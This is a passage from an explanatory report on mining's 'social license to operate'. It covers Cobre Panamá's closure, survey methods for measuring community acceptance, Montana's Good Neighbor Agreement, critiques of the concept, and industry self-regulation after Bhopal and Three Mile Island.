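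Eliminating the risk of a nine-month delay would be worth at most $225 million, so that risk alone could not justify a redesign on the scale of Quellaveco, at $1.7 billion. Such a redesign could make sense if the company might otherwise lose the whole project. If the project were worth $5 billion, the redesign would have to cut the chance of losing it by at least 34 percentage points.

The 30% is the weakest number in this calculation. It can't be estimated from the 50 cases, since they were all chosen because a conflict had occurred, and a company's own guess may be badly wrong, as Kennedy's was at Esquel. If the true chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $37.5 million, and the new water source would no longer pay for itself.

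More seriously, the calculation includes only the company's losses. If moving the dam would spare farmers $300 million in damage, it would be worth doing for everyone taken together, but a company relying on this calculation would still decide against it. The company would also choose to hire guards or pay off a few local leaders instead of cleaning up the water, if that reduced the chance of delay more cheaply. Franks and colleagues worried that companies would learn to budget for conflict without dealing with its causes. At least one already had, by including a 50% margin in a project's construction costs to cover delays caused by the community.

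### Cobre Panamá

Cobre Panamá, an open-pit copper mine near Panama's Caribbean coast, is hard to reconcile with the claim that opponents have the most leverage early, because it had been producing for years when it closed. Its owner, the Canadian company First Quantum Minerals, got 350,400 tonnes of copper from it in 2022, and it supplied around 1% of the world's copper at the time of its closure, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *What Could a Cobre Panamá Restart Mean for Global Copper Supply?* (2026).

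On 20 October 2023 Panama's government signed into law a new contract for the mine, after rushing it through the National Assembly. More than a month of mass demonstrations and road closures followed (Infobae, *Mulino aclara que la consulta pública sobre la mina de cobre*, 2026). AFP reported five deaths and more than 500 arrests (Tahiti Infos, *Pourquoi le Panama souhaite réactiver une immense mine de cuivre*, 2026). In early November, Panama banned new metal-mining concessions. On 27 November the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law that approved the contract, and the mine stopped operating. The state had awarded the contract directly, without following the required procedure (Infobae, *Conversaciones sobre posible reapertura de la mina de cobre de Minera Panamá*, 2026). The court also found that citizens had not had enough say (The Rio Times, *Panama Hires Firm to Consult Public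 on Mine*, 2026).

The new contract probably explains why opponents could close a mine that was already making money. It gave them a government decision to organize against and a document to challenge in court. A project may therefore be vulnerable whenever the company needs something from the state, which is most common early on but can happen later. The effects of the protests and the lawsuit are hard to separate. Without the protests, the contract would still have had legal defects, but it seems unlikely that Panama would have banned new concessions within two weeks. In the three-license model, First Quantum lost its regulatory license after much of the public had refused it a social license.

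The closure was expensive for both First Quantum, which got 46.8% of its copper from the mine in 2023, and Panama, where the mine had accounted for about 5% of economic output. The trade minister said the closure eliminated 7,000 direct and 40,000 indirect jobs, according to The Rio Times' *Panama Meets Copper Mine Owner, Sets Terms* (2026). First Quantum and its partners have claimed some $27 billion in damages, about 30% of Panama's annual output. If they won close to that, taxpayers would bear much of the cost of stopping the mine, but such claims can shrink greatly, as Bear Creek's did in Peru. By late 2026, one of the four arbitrations had been withdrawn and the others were suspended, according to The Rio Times' *Panama Lawmakers Want Mine Talks Made Public* (2026).

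At the start of December 2026, the mine was still closed to new digging. In April the government had let First Quantum process ore dug up before the closure, partly because the stored rock could leak acid. First Quantum Minerals' *Government of Panama Approves Processing of Stockpiled Ore at Cobre Panamá* (2026) says this involved no new drilling or blasting. The company sold $203 million worth of metal from July to September, but its gross profit was $13 million, according to Infobae's *Cobre Panamá vendió 13.463 toneladas de cobre y registró ingresos* (2026).

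Panama may let the Cobre Panamá mine reopen to fund its permanent closure, which the government estimates could take up to two decades and cost $3.4 billion. In September, a committee of ministers recommended negotiating a restart on those terms (Jamasmie, 2026, *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart*). President José Raúl Mulino announced formal talks on 16 November. Environmental groups, Indigenous representatives and students protested in Panama City the next day (Balboa News, 2026, *Protesters oppose Cobre Panamá restart as talks approach*). People near the mine are divided. A former employee told AFP that a restart would encourage thousands of families, while a member of a local farmers' movement wanted the mine closed for good.

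The government held its first meeting with the company on 23 November but says it has approved nothing. It cannot restore the old contract, and the ban on new concessions still stands. It plans non-binding public consultations from January 2027. Opponents quoted in The Rio Times' *Panama Asks Treaty Panel to Watch Mine Talks* (2026) call the restart plan a concession in disguise.

### Communities that cannot impose costs

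Panama's protesters could fill the streets of the capital, and they had a court willing to rule against the government. Many communities have neither advantage, which is one reason Vanclay warns against treating silence as acceptance. Franks and colleagues note that repression in authoritarian states can prevent people from expressing grievances publicly, and they think government regulation and international codes matter most in such places.

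Two mines can therefore do the same damage and face very different costs. If one loses $20 million a week to a blockade and the other loses nothing, the difference may come from how well the neighbors can organize or how the police treat them. A company that decides how much care to take based on the cost of conflict will take the least care where people are least able to disrupt its work.

The 50 cases call for caution because they include only conflicts that became visible, which leaves out communities that were too poor or too frightened to start one.

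## Can community acceptance be measured, and what predicts it?

Researchers survey people to learn whether they accept a mine, because the absence of a blockade doesn't show that they do. The surveys give a fairly good estimate of how many people favor a mine, but are less useful for learning why. Averaging the answers into a single score can also obscure the views of the people most likely to blockade the mine.

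### From a pyramid to a score

In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants who work with mining companies, described the social license as a pyramid with four levels. At the lowest level, people withhold the license or have withdrawn it. The higher levels are, in ascending order, acceptance, approval and identification with the project, when people see the mine's future as their own.

A company has to cross a threshold to reach each higher level. People accept a mine once they consider it legitimate, for example because the company asked the village assembly before drilling, as local custom requires. They approve of the mine once they find the company credible, meaning it tells them the truth and keeps its promises. They identify with the mine only when they fully trust the company to look after their interests. The levels are supposed to be cumulative, so people who trust the company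 should also find it credible and legitimate.

The pyramid grew out of a study of how acceptance of one Bolivian mine changed over 15 years. Boutilier and Thomson then tried to measure the levels at the same mine, as they describe in *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*. They asked representatives of groups with a stake in the mine to rate their agreement with about two dozen statements on a 5-point scale. Adding up the ratings gives a score. On a later version with 15 statements, a farmers' leader who rated ten statements 4 and the other five 2 would score 50 out of 75, an average of 3.3 per statement.

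The total scores matched what people said about supporting or opposing the mine, but the answers did not fit the cumulative order of levels that the pyramid predicts. Boutilier and Thomson revised the statements in Australia, Bolivia and Mexico, and the 15 that remained fell into four groups that did fit the order. The result also led them to modify the model, so the support is weaker than if the original statements had fitted the original pyramid. Boutilier (2017), in *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, later cut the list to 12 statements that people tend to answer alike, which suits a single score better than separate levels.

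Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used a more direct measure. In *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects* (McCrea, Walton and Measham, 2018), they asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that they would tolerate, accept, approve of and embrace a mine. The scale's reliability was 0.97, which implies that the answers to any two questions typically correlated at about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The answers seem mostly to reflect how favorable a person was overall, so the scale is not a good way to distinguish tolerating a mine from embracing it, if those are different states of mind.

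### Trust as the link

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, tried to explain why some people accept a mine more than others do, using data collected over time in an Australian mining region. Their model includes acceptance of the mine, trust in the company, the mine's harm to social infrastructure (services such as housing and health care), the amount and quality of people's contact with company staff, and procedural fairness, which means that the company listens to people and treats them with respect when it makes decisions.

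The researchers used a path model, which is a set of equations fitted to the same data. A simplified version of theirs would be:

trust = (a × fairness) + (b × contact quality) − (c × harm) + error

acceptance = (d × trust) + error

The standard way to calculate the effect of fairness on acceptance through trust is a × d, where a is the effect of fairness on trust and d is the effect of trust on acceptance. As an invented example, suppose that people who rate the company one point higher on fairness trust it 0.5 points more, other things equal, and that each extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. Then a one-point difference in fairness goes with a difference of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points in acceptance through trust.

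Moffat and Zhang found that harm to social infrastructure, the quality of contact and procedural fairness all affected acceptance through trust. They do not emphasize the amount of contact, which is plausible, since frequent contact is unlikely to increase acceptance if company staff are rude.

This result seems to conflict with the pyramid, in which people can accept a mine long before they trust the company. In the path model, trust leads them to accept it. Both could be true if trust comes in degrees, with a little helping people tolerate a mine and a great deal needed before they identify with it. But the two models imply different answers to whether a company can operate without being trusted.

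The trust result has held up in at least one other place. In her master's thesis, *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) replicated the model with data from a consultancy project near a mine in southern Portugal. She separated the mine's benefits from its harms and found that benefits had the greater influence. She also found that trust in the company's integrity and trust in its competence had distinct roles.

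McCrea and colleagues fitted a larger model that accounted for 79% of the variation in people's trust and 71% of the variation in their acceptance. Perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance. People's intention to resist the mine was more closely linked to perceived harm, while their intention to take part, for instance by joining a committee, was more closely linked to perceived benefits.

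### What the arrows can't show

Researchers choose the direction of the arrows in a path model. The data can show that a model fits badly, but a model that fits well may fit equally well with some arrows reversed. A woman whose son works at the mine may accept it for that reason and then judge its staff to be fair and trustworthy. Her answers would look like those of a neighbor who accepted the mine because the staff had treated him fairly.

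Following the same people over time helps, because researchers can check whether those who trusted the company at the first survey became more accepting by the second. Even then, another factor, such as people's views about the environment, could influence both trust and acceptance. McCrea and colleagues found that about 46% of the people they surveyed thought that the environment is fragile and that protecting it requires large changes in human behavior. These people gave less favorable answers about the company's fairness, its trustworthiness, the benefits of the mine and nearly everything else. Some of the correlation between trust and acceptance may therefore come from views that people held before they had heard of the company.

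The questions also overlap. One was whether people could trust the company to do the right thing, and another, in the same block of the questionnaire, was whether it was open, honest and transparent. Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, so part of the 79% may come from asking much the same thing twice.

An experiment by McCrea and colleagues avoids many of these problems. They asked people in regional Australia to imagine that a fictitious company, Nortor Mining Corporation, planned a mine near their home, and randomly assigned each person one of four letters from the company. The basic letter described the project and invited people to a meeting. The second added a forecast of 200 to 400 local jobs. The third instead added information on government rules and a proposed committee, on which residents would hold five of the nine seats. The fourth included all of this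 information. The report gives the sample as 1,221 people, but the groups it lists add up to 1,121.

The information about rules and the committee raised trust and acceptance and made people less inclined to oppose the mine. The information about jobs led people to expect more benefits but had no significant effect on acceptance. Yet perceived benefits mattered most in the path model, which was fitted to the same people's answers.

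This has at least two possible explanations. The job forecast may have raised people's expectations too little to have a detectable effect on acceptance, and the researchers suggest that this letter was the weaker one. Or perhaps people who already like mining expect it to bring benefits, in which case promising more jobs would not win over anyone else. Either way, the ranking of predictors in a path model is a poor guide to what a company should spend money on.

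The experiment's positive result also offers limited reassurance, because the effects were small and the committee did not exist. People became more accepting because a company promised to listen, though they could not check whether it would. The letter is therefore an example of successful legitimation, and a company that never intended to hold a meeting could have sent the same one.

### How an average hides a blockade

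Suppose that two villages of 1,000 adults each rate a nearby mine from 1 (reject) to 5 (embrace). Both average 3.5.

| Answer | People in village A | People in village B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 500 | 150 |
| 4 | 500 | 300 |
| 5 | 0 | 300 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

Nobody in village A is hostile to the mine. In village B, the 150 people who reject it live along the only road to the port, and a third of them are willing to block that road. Those 50 people can take turns and keep it closed for weeks, and the 600 people who gave the mine a 4 or a 5 can't easily stop them.

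A manager whose bonus depends on the average has two ways to raise it in village B. The mine could pay for a sports hall and move all 300 people who answered 4 up to 5, or it could stop the dust along the road and move the 150 opponents from 1 to 3. Either change would raise the average to 3.8, but only the second would make a blockade less likely.

Real surveys show how much an average can leave out. GISERA's *Perceptions of coal seam gas in Queensland 2014–24* (2025) reports four surveys in the Western Downs, a farming region where companies extract natural gas from coal beds. GISERA is a research alliance of CSIRO, Australian governments and industry, with rules meant to protect the researchers' independence. The table gives the percentage of residents who chose each answer. The averages were calculated for this report by scoring "reject" as 1 and "embrace" as 5.

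| Year | Reject | Tolerate | Accept | Approve | Embrace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.8 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| 2016 | 13.4 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 2018 | 8.9 | 33.1 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 3.0 |

GISERA concludes that attitudes have become more positive, and they clearly have since their low point in 2016. Over the whole decade, the share of people who embrace gas nearly doubled, but the share who reject or merely tolerate it fell only from 41% to 39%. Most of the gain was among people who already liked the industry or came to like it a lot. The region has almost 35,000 residents, so the 8% who reject gas probably include well over a thousand adults.

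The surveys also can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The researchers drew residents at random from lists of phone numbers each time, so they tracked the region rather than individuals. Some opponents may have moved away or refused to answer. The response rate in 2018 was 26%, which GISERA's *Trends in community wellbeing and local attitudes to CSG development 2014-2016-2018* (2019) calls very good for a half-hour phone survey. In 2024, more than 40% of residents said they seldom or never thought or talked about gas, so some of what the surveys record as acceptance may be closer to Suchman's cognitive legitimacy, in which people have stopped considering the question.

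### Whose answers count?

An average also depends on which people the researcher surveys. Suppose 500 people live downstream of village B and rate the mine 2 on average. Including them lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.0, although nobody has changed their opinion. At Las Bambas, a survey of the people around the pit would have missed those who blocked the road.

Surveying representatives of groups, as Boutilier and Thomson did, makes it easier to include a small group that controls a road. But the researcher must know that the group exists, and its leader may not share its members' views. A random sample avoids both problems but may include only a few of the people who matter most to the company. A sample of 100 adults in village B would contain about five of the 50 who are ready to block the road.

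Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, reviewed the literature and found no agreement on who counts as a stakeholder or how to weigh conflicting opinions. In their own model of how one person reaches a judgment, the person picks up information, forms a view of the project and of what other people think of it, and interprets those views in light of existing beliefs. This leads to judgments of legitimacy and trust, and then to an overall verdict. The model is based on earlier papers, not a survey, so its steps are hypotheses to test. The last step is the most useful part, because it recognizes that a verdict affects the project only if the person acts on it. An accurate survey could therefore find widespread rejection of a mine that runs without interruption.

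National surveys about mining largely measure opinion of the industry and its regulators, because most respondents do not live near a mine, whereas a host community also judges the company operating there. *Building trust is key to mining's 'social licence'* (CSIRO, 2014) reports a 2014 survey of more than 5,000 Australians, who considered mining worthwhile on balance, though the lead researcher, Kieren Moffat, called this support "fragile". *A balancing act* (Zhang and Moffat, 2015) found, in a separate national sample of 2,590 people, that the effect of environmental damage on acceptance depended on how confident people were that laws and regulators could hold the industry to account.

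The people who live nearest to mining are not always the most hostile to it. McCrea and colleagues compared their regional sample with an earlier survey of people in Australia's capital cities, who had read about the same imaginary iron ore mine. Regional residents were more favorable overall, although the surveys were about two years apart and no single measure differed significantly. One way to handle such differences is to drop the idea of a single license. Learning for Sustainability's *Social license to operate* summarizes a 2014 paper by Dare, Schirmer and Vanclay, who argue for a continuum of licenses at different levels of society. A mine could then have a license from the nation but not from the village, a difference that would be lost in an average.

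### Should anyone try to measure it?

One difficulty is deciding what to measure. Vanclay notes that acceptance, legitimacy and trust are all ways of describing a social license. Researchers can survey people about each of these, but it isn't clear which answer would measure the license.

Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) argue that managers can use the idea of a social license only if they can measure it, which they say means measuring the political and social risks and opportunities that stakeholders present. Companies have good reason to want this information, but it doesn't show how far people approve of the mine. If the police kept the 150 opponents in village B away from the road, the risk to the company would fall, but nobody would approve of the mine more than before.

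So there is good reason to doubt a company that claims a social license because it scored 3.5. There is much less reason to object to asking people whether they trust the company or would tolerate a second pit, and then publishing how many gave each answer and where they live. Without such surveys, only people able to make trouble would be heard.

Even a perfect survey could not show whether people ought to accept a mine. *The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that a community's approval is one consideration among others and cannot settle that question.

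## How do companies manage community acceptance, and does it change what they do?

Companies have several tools for winning and keeping a social license. Any of them can change how a mine operates, but most can also make people happier about the mine without changing it. A tool seems more likely to change what a company does if outsiders can check the company's conduct and make it keep its promises.

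| Tool | What the company gives | What it gets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early consultation | Information and some influence over the plans | Objections while changes are still cheap | People learn too little to know what to object to |
| Community development agreement | Money and promises, in a contract | Support, or fewer lawsuits | The signatories don't speak for everyone affected |
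| Local hiring | Jobs and training | Neighbors who want the mine to stay open | People who need the wages stop complaining |
| Grievance procedure | A hearing and sometimes compensation | Early warning of trouble | The company judges complaints against itself |
| Joint environmental monitoring | Access to the site and its data | Measurements that people believe | Nobody has to act on the results |
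| Redesign | Money, time or lost production | An end to the cause of the complaint | The company fixes what is visible or cheap |
| Sponsorship and public relations | Money for clinics, sports clubs or advertising | Goodwill and publicity | The pollution continues |

The Sydvaranger iron mine in northern Norway shows how consultation and local jobs can both fail. *Social license to operate* (Glückler and Gutiérrez, 2025) recounts the case using other researchers' interviews. The mine had run from 1910 to 1997, and nobody resisted when a company reopened it in 2009. Residents had read a short notice about restarting the old mine and thought they knew what that meant. The company soon wanted to double production and began using chemicals that its permit did not cover. Residents later said they had not known about the chemicals or the extra waste going into the fjord. Some said they had been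 "asleep", and they came to believe that officials cared mainly about protecting the jobs.

Meetings don't necessarily help. On Bangka Island in Indonesia, villagers at first accepted offshore tin dredging without knowing much about its effects, despite public consultations. A quarter of the supporters admitted they were just following the majority. At Esquel, the Argentine city that voted against a gold mine, the provincial government refused to show residents the environmental impact assessment because it was "too technical".

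An agreement with a mining company can leave out people the mine affects. In 2004, Tahera Diamond signed an agreement with the Kitikmeot Inuit Organisation in the Canadian Arctic. *Social licence, power imbalances and levels of consciousness* found that acceptance in the hamlet of Cambridge Bay was uneven and reflected who had the power to make decisions.

The grievance process at Porgera, a gold mine in Papua New Guinea, failed far more seriously. *Differentiated social risk* (Kemp, Worden and Owen, 2016) cites a report by human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard on gang rapes of women by the mine's security guards. People had raised allegations of abuse for a decade before the mine's owner, Barrick Gold, responded. Barrick had taken over the mine in 2006 when it bought Placer Dome, Jim Cooney's old company, and it agreed to investigate only after Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International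 and others launched a global campaign. It found that the abuses had happened, disciplined employees and offered the victims compensation on the condition that they sign away their right to sue.

### An agreement with ranchers in Montana

The Stillwater Mining Company mines platinum and palladium at two sites in south-central Montana. In 1996 it asked to expand the older mine, and state and federal agencies approved the plan in November 1998. Three months later the Northern Plains Resource Council, which ranchers, farmers and conservationists had founded in the 1970s, and one of its local affiliates sued the state. Another affiliate was objecting to a wastewater permit for the second mine, East Boulder. The company began talks with the three groups in May 1999, and all four parties signed a contract on 8 May 2000.

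The latest version, Stillwater Mining Company and Northern Plains Resource Council's *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2023), gives the groups a right to the data, studies and audits produced under it. These are public unless the company can justify calling them trade secrets or confidential business information. The groups can inspect the mines, usually with a day's notice, and take photographs and their own samples. If the data show a breach of the agreement, the groups may have to keep quiet about it for 60 days while the company fixes it, unless the company has broken environmental law or made much the same mistake before.

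The company pays for most of this. It reimburses the groups up to $135,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, for scientists, sampling and travel. It also pays for audits and studies by outside experts, whom the company and the groups choose together. If the two sides can't agree, each nominates three candidates and can strike out two of the other's. They then draw a name from those left.

Each mine has a committee with two members from the company and two from the groups, so neither side can outvote the other. Paul Hawks, a rancher who took part from the start, told Public News Service (2020) that equal votes kept both sides talking, and that trust grew out of the personal relationships that followed. If the committee can't settle an issue within 120 days, the issue can go to binding arbitration. If the company fails to do something the contract requires, the groups can ask a court to order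 it to comply.

The contract also requires the company to adopt a cleaner technology when the combined benefits to the company, the local community and the environment outweigh the costs. Suppose a water treatment system costs $3 million, saves the company $1 million and spares ranchers $4 million in damage. A company that counted only its own costs and savings would refuse to build the system, because it would lose $2 million. Under the agreement, the company would have to build it because the combined benefits are $5 million.

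But the arbitrators' decisions on technology bind the company only up to $1 million a year. If the whole $3 million fell due in one year, the company could refuse to pay the other $2 million, and the groups would get only a chance to address its board of directors. The groups also promised not to appeal against permits for any technology the company adopts because of the agreement.

Twenty-three years on, the parties list a good deal of completed or continuing work, including an environmental audit, studies of water and fish, plans to reduce traffic, and easements that restrict development on some of the company's land. They write that the company has gone well beyond what the law requires. This is their own assessment, and the company had won environmental awards before it signed, so it is hard to know how much of its good conduct is due to the agreement.

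Nitrogen levels in the groundwater at East Boulder rose despite the agreement, and in 2014 the parties added a plan to monitor the water and respond to changes. They later replaced it with new plans for both mines after finding elevated nitrogen downslope of where each mine discharges water. The groups had the data and a right to take part in the response, which is more than most neighbors of a mine have, but they could not prevent the rise in nitrogen.

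The Good Neighbor Agreement has become expensive, largely because of the cost of outside engineers, according to Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement*. The two sides still disagree about how much closing the mines will cost, and some residents think the groups are holding back the local economy. SEJ's *Can a Mining Corporation Ever Truly Be A Good Neighbor?* says the original contract did not provide for the expansion that the mines' new owner, Sibanye-Stillwater, wanted twenty years later. The parties had partly dealt with this in 2016 by agreeing on how to review larger waste sites. World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Snapshot* calls the agreement unique in the mining industry, so the agreement is better evidence of what a company can accept than of what companies usually do.

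### Changing the project, paying for it, or changing minds

A company can respond to a complaint by changing the project, compensating the people affected, or changing what they think of the project. The Montana agreement does some of each. Buses take cars off the valley roads, the easements partly compensate for land the mines use, and open data may convince worried neighbors that their water is safe.

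Suppose three mines each leak nitrogen into a creek, and each gets 40 complaints a year. The first mine lines its waste pond. The second pays for new wells for the ranchers downstream. The third holds open days and hires a liaison officer. The next year, each mine gets ten complaints. All three companies can truthfully report a 75% drop in complaints, although only the first mine's creek is cleaner.

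Compensation and persuasion can be as good as changing the project, or better. A rancher may prefer a new well to a lined pond, and when neighbors are wrong about a danger, the honest response is to show them the evidence. But a new well doesn't help the fish or a family that the company hasn't paid, and persuasion doesn't protect anyone if the danger is real.

Outsiders often can't tell these responses apart because the same tool can serve any of them. A monitoring committee might find a leak and get it fixed, or it might only meet twice a year to review favorable data. Companies also tend to publicize activities rather than results. Albemarle, an American company that extracts lithium in Chile's Atacama desert, reports that its payments to Indigenous communities have funded more than 80 projects, including a solar plant, but this doesn't show what is happening to the water.

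Some companies also mean to mislead. Breakey's *The Social Licence to Operate* describes how a company can cite a certificate and a recent town hall meeting, then declare that it has a social license. A sincere company would probably cite the same things. Breakey also points out that activists can misuse the term by demanding that a project stop while refusing to look at any evidence in its favor.

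The best way to tell whether the project has changed is to have someone the company doesn't control measure the creek before and after, and compare it with the creek at a similar mine. Such monitoring can make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Outsiders know about the nitrogen in Montana partly because the agreement provides for sampling and makes the data public.

### Risk to the project and risk to people

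The critics' most basic objection is that companies use the social license to protect themselves. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, base this on a close reading of *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report on mining and sustainable development that portrayed the industry as widely distrusted and threatened by opposition groups. Owen and Kemp argue that companies adopted the social license in response, to keep the industry viable. They accept that it drew managers' attention to social issues, but think it offers no shared plan for what mining should do for the people around it, because companies approach those people defensively.

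The history of the phrase supports this, since the managers who spread it were mostly describing a risk to their business. The Montana agreement partly supports it too. Its stated objectives are to limit harm, share information, give the groups a say and avoid lawsuits. None of them concerns how the mines might help the area develop. But a company facing a lawsuit agreed to let ranchers inspect its mines and to pay for their scientists, so a self-interested motive does not reliably predict how much a company will concede.

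Kemp and colleagues make the objection more precise by separating two things that mining companies call "social risk": the risk that a mine will harm people and the risk that people will harm the mine's business. In 2012, Barrick's community relations standard defined social risk as "a risk to the business related to external stakeholders". Anglo American's 2014 definition covered risks both to the business and to people outside it.

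The two risks are connected, because people harmed by a mine may block its road. Kemp and colleagues call this a rebound. A company that watches only for rebounds will miss harm to people who can't cause one. At Porgera, the company did not act on the women's complaints until international organizations took them up. At Rio Tinto's Argyle diamond mine in Western Australia, the early anthropological work overlooked sites sacred to Miriuwung and Gija women. The women tried for years to assert their rights over the land before the company put things right.

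A third case shows that even a company that listened to every complaint could miss a serious danger, because neighbors can't protest against a danger nobody has told them about. The waste dam at the Samarco iron mine in Brazil had been in place since 1977 and was not thought to pose a significant risk to local people until it collapsed in November 2015, killing people and destroying hundreds of homes.

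The distinction between risks to people and risks to the company seems to be the best supported of the criticisms, because it rests on companies' own definitions and on cases where people were harmed but the mine kept operating. It is less clear how often companies confuse the two. Kemp and colleagues found little research on how mining staff assess risk, so they relied on written policies, and staff may do better or worse than those policies suggest.

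Glückler and Gutiérrez object that managers treat the social license as something a company can secure by itself, which encourages them to appease people with visible projects instead of addressing the causes of discontent. One manager told them that some companies will fund only education, even where people need something else more. They add that silence doesn't always mean acceptance, citing Venezuela, where the police suppress dissent and the government and Chevron signed a contract to expand oil production without consulting the communities affected.

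They instead define a social license as a stable pattern of dealings between a company and a community, based on expectations that both consider legitimate and each can enforce. This definition would exclude a mine whose neighbors are too frightened to complain. They acknowledge that it works less well in a town that depends on one employer, where the company may be meeting people's expectations only because they have learned to expect so little.

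### Does the idea leave room to say no?

Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023), in *Social Licence to Operate*, reject the idea of a social license altogether. They argue that it carries colonial assumptions, by which they mean ways of thinking, rooted in ideas of racial difference, that make it seem natural for companies to take resources from other people's land. They find three such assumptions in the research.

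Someone who accepts three common assumptions about mining will ask on what terms a mine should go ahead, and will hardly consider that people might want no mine at all. The first is that everyone wants the kind of economic development that mining brings, so a community that objects must want a larger share of the benefits or stricter safeguards. The second is that local governments are too weak, and communities too divided, for formal consent to work. The third is that companies behave best when they regulate themselves.

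Murrey and colleagues also blame researchers for making the idea respectable. They reviewed nine key works and traced the authors' links to industry. Their most telling example is Moffat and Zhang's study of trust. Murrey and colleagues say a coal seam gas company provided funding for the study, helped develop the survey and supplied the database of people to question.

Industry links are a good reason to read such studies carefully, but they don't show that the results are wrong. Murrey and colleagues chose works partly because the writers were influential and had strong connections to industry, so their review can't show that such links are typical of the field.

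The claim that the idea of a social license restricts what communities can imagine is harder to test. Esquel is evidence against its strongest form, because residents there wanted no mine at all and got their way. There is better support for the narrower claim that a company seeking acceptance instead of consent has an easier standard to meet and does not have to find out whether people would have refused.

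### What communities and staff can do with it

Defenders of the social license agree that companies misuse it. In *Comparing reflexive and assertive approaches to social licence and social impact assessment*, Parsons and Luke (2021) contrast two ways of using the idea. In the assertive approach, people pick data selectively to "prove" that a community approves of a project. In the reflexive approach, they study the community's views rigorously, impartially and openly. Vanclay agrees and adds that reflexive use of the term empowers communities and motivates project staff to take local views seriously. Parsons and Luke think this approach is more likely to prevail where assessors have professional independence and regulators support it. Companies rarely have much reason to create those conditions themselves, so this defense of the social license depends a good deal on the state.

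Some evidence suggests that the term "social license" can help people inside a company. At MacMillan Bloedel, the forestry company whose managers had to make up their own definition of the term, the chief executive also ordered a complete review of forestry practices. The company rethought clear-cutting, and its old adversary Greenpeace toasted it with champagne. But the chief executive had earlier revived an asbestos manufacturer that nearly collapsed because it ignored the social consequences of its product, so he had his own reasons to act, and his managers had to follow him whatever words he used. A case in which a junior employee invoked the social license would be a better test of whether the term itself helps.

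Jerry Ellis of BHP spoke about needing a social license in December 1996, six months after the company had settled out of court with landowners at Ok Tedi who had sued it. Even then, he said that BHP had managed its existing policy badly, not that the policy was wrong.

A lithium project on Chile's Atacama salt flat is further evidence of what communities can gain. In 2009 Rockwood Lithium, now part of Albemarle, applied to expand its evaporation ponds there, at first seeking only a government permit. The Indigenous community of Toconao complained that the project would bring few benefits and that the company excluded the community from monitoring the water, and in 2011 officials rejected the application. The company began talks with the council representing 18 local communities, and in 2016 it got its permit and signed an agreement with them.

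Under the agreement, Albemarle has committed to pay 3.5% of its sales each year. According to Glückler and Gutiérrez, there is also a permanent working group, joint monitoring of the salt flat, and a team of environmental professionals to help the communities oversee the company. Glückler and Gutiérrez did no fieldwork and could not confirm that the agreement helped to win the permit. Officials had sent back the company's impact assessment for improvement in the meantime, so the law probably played some part.

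O'Faircheallaigh and Babidge (2023), in *Negotiated Agreements, Indigenous Peoples and Extractive Industry in the Salar de Atacama*, criticize researchers who see negotiated agreements as only giving the appearance of consent, pointing out that Indigenous peoples may use them as part of their own broader strategy. Later events fit this view. In 2024, protests disrupted the logistics of SQM, the other lithium producer on the salt flat, and the company and its partner Codelco then held dozens of meetings with local groups. Yermin Basques, the leader of Toconao, said the communities "have the power to close the salt flat if needed", quoted in Reuters' *As Chile revs up lithium plans, Indigenous people demand more control*.

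That power comes from being able to interrupt production, and Basques described it without using the phrase "social license." The agreement may make the power harder to use, because a community that receives a share of sales loses income when lithium production stops. The Indigenous communities are divided over their agreements with both companies, according to Devpolicy's *The Lithium Triangle* (2026). SQM and Codelco plan to keep extracting lithium there until 2060.

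## How do nuclear and chemical companies protect a reputation they share?

The communities around Chile's salt flat know which companies they are dealing with. Most people know much less about their country's chemical plants and reactors, and tend to judge the industry as a whole. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual chemical companies from the industry.

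An accident at one company hurts the reputation of others in its industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%. Bhopal was the worst of several accidents in that decade, so the polls can't show how much of the fall it caused.

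### Why each company is tempted to rely on the others

Suppose an industry has 50 companies, and an accident at one would cost that company $1 billion and each of the others $200 million, through lost customers and stricter rules. One company could spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts its chance of an accident by two percentage points. The precaution would save the company an expected $20 million (0.02 × $1 billion) and the others a combined $196 million (0.02 × 49 × $200 million). After the cost of the precaution, the industry as a whole would gain $166 million but the company would lose $30 million, so it skips the precaution and hopes the others are more careful, which economists call free riding.

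A very large company has less reason to free ride because it bears more of the damage to the industry's name. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example. Smaller companies need another reason to take care, and an industry can try to provide one through self-regulation, which means writing and enforcing rules for its own members. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied such rules, trade associations have imposed environmental rules on their members only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

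Self-regulation can fail in two ways. Careless companies may join to hide among careful ones (adverse selection), and members may sign the code without doing the work, a form of moral hazard. Both are easier when outsiders can't see how each member performs. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers.

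### Inspections by competitors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Joseph Rees gives the fullest account of it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to how each operator, after the accident, depended on the least careful company in the industry.

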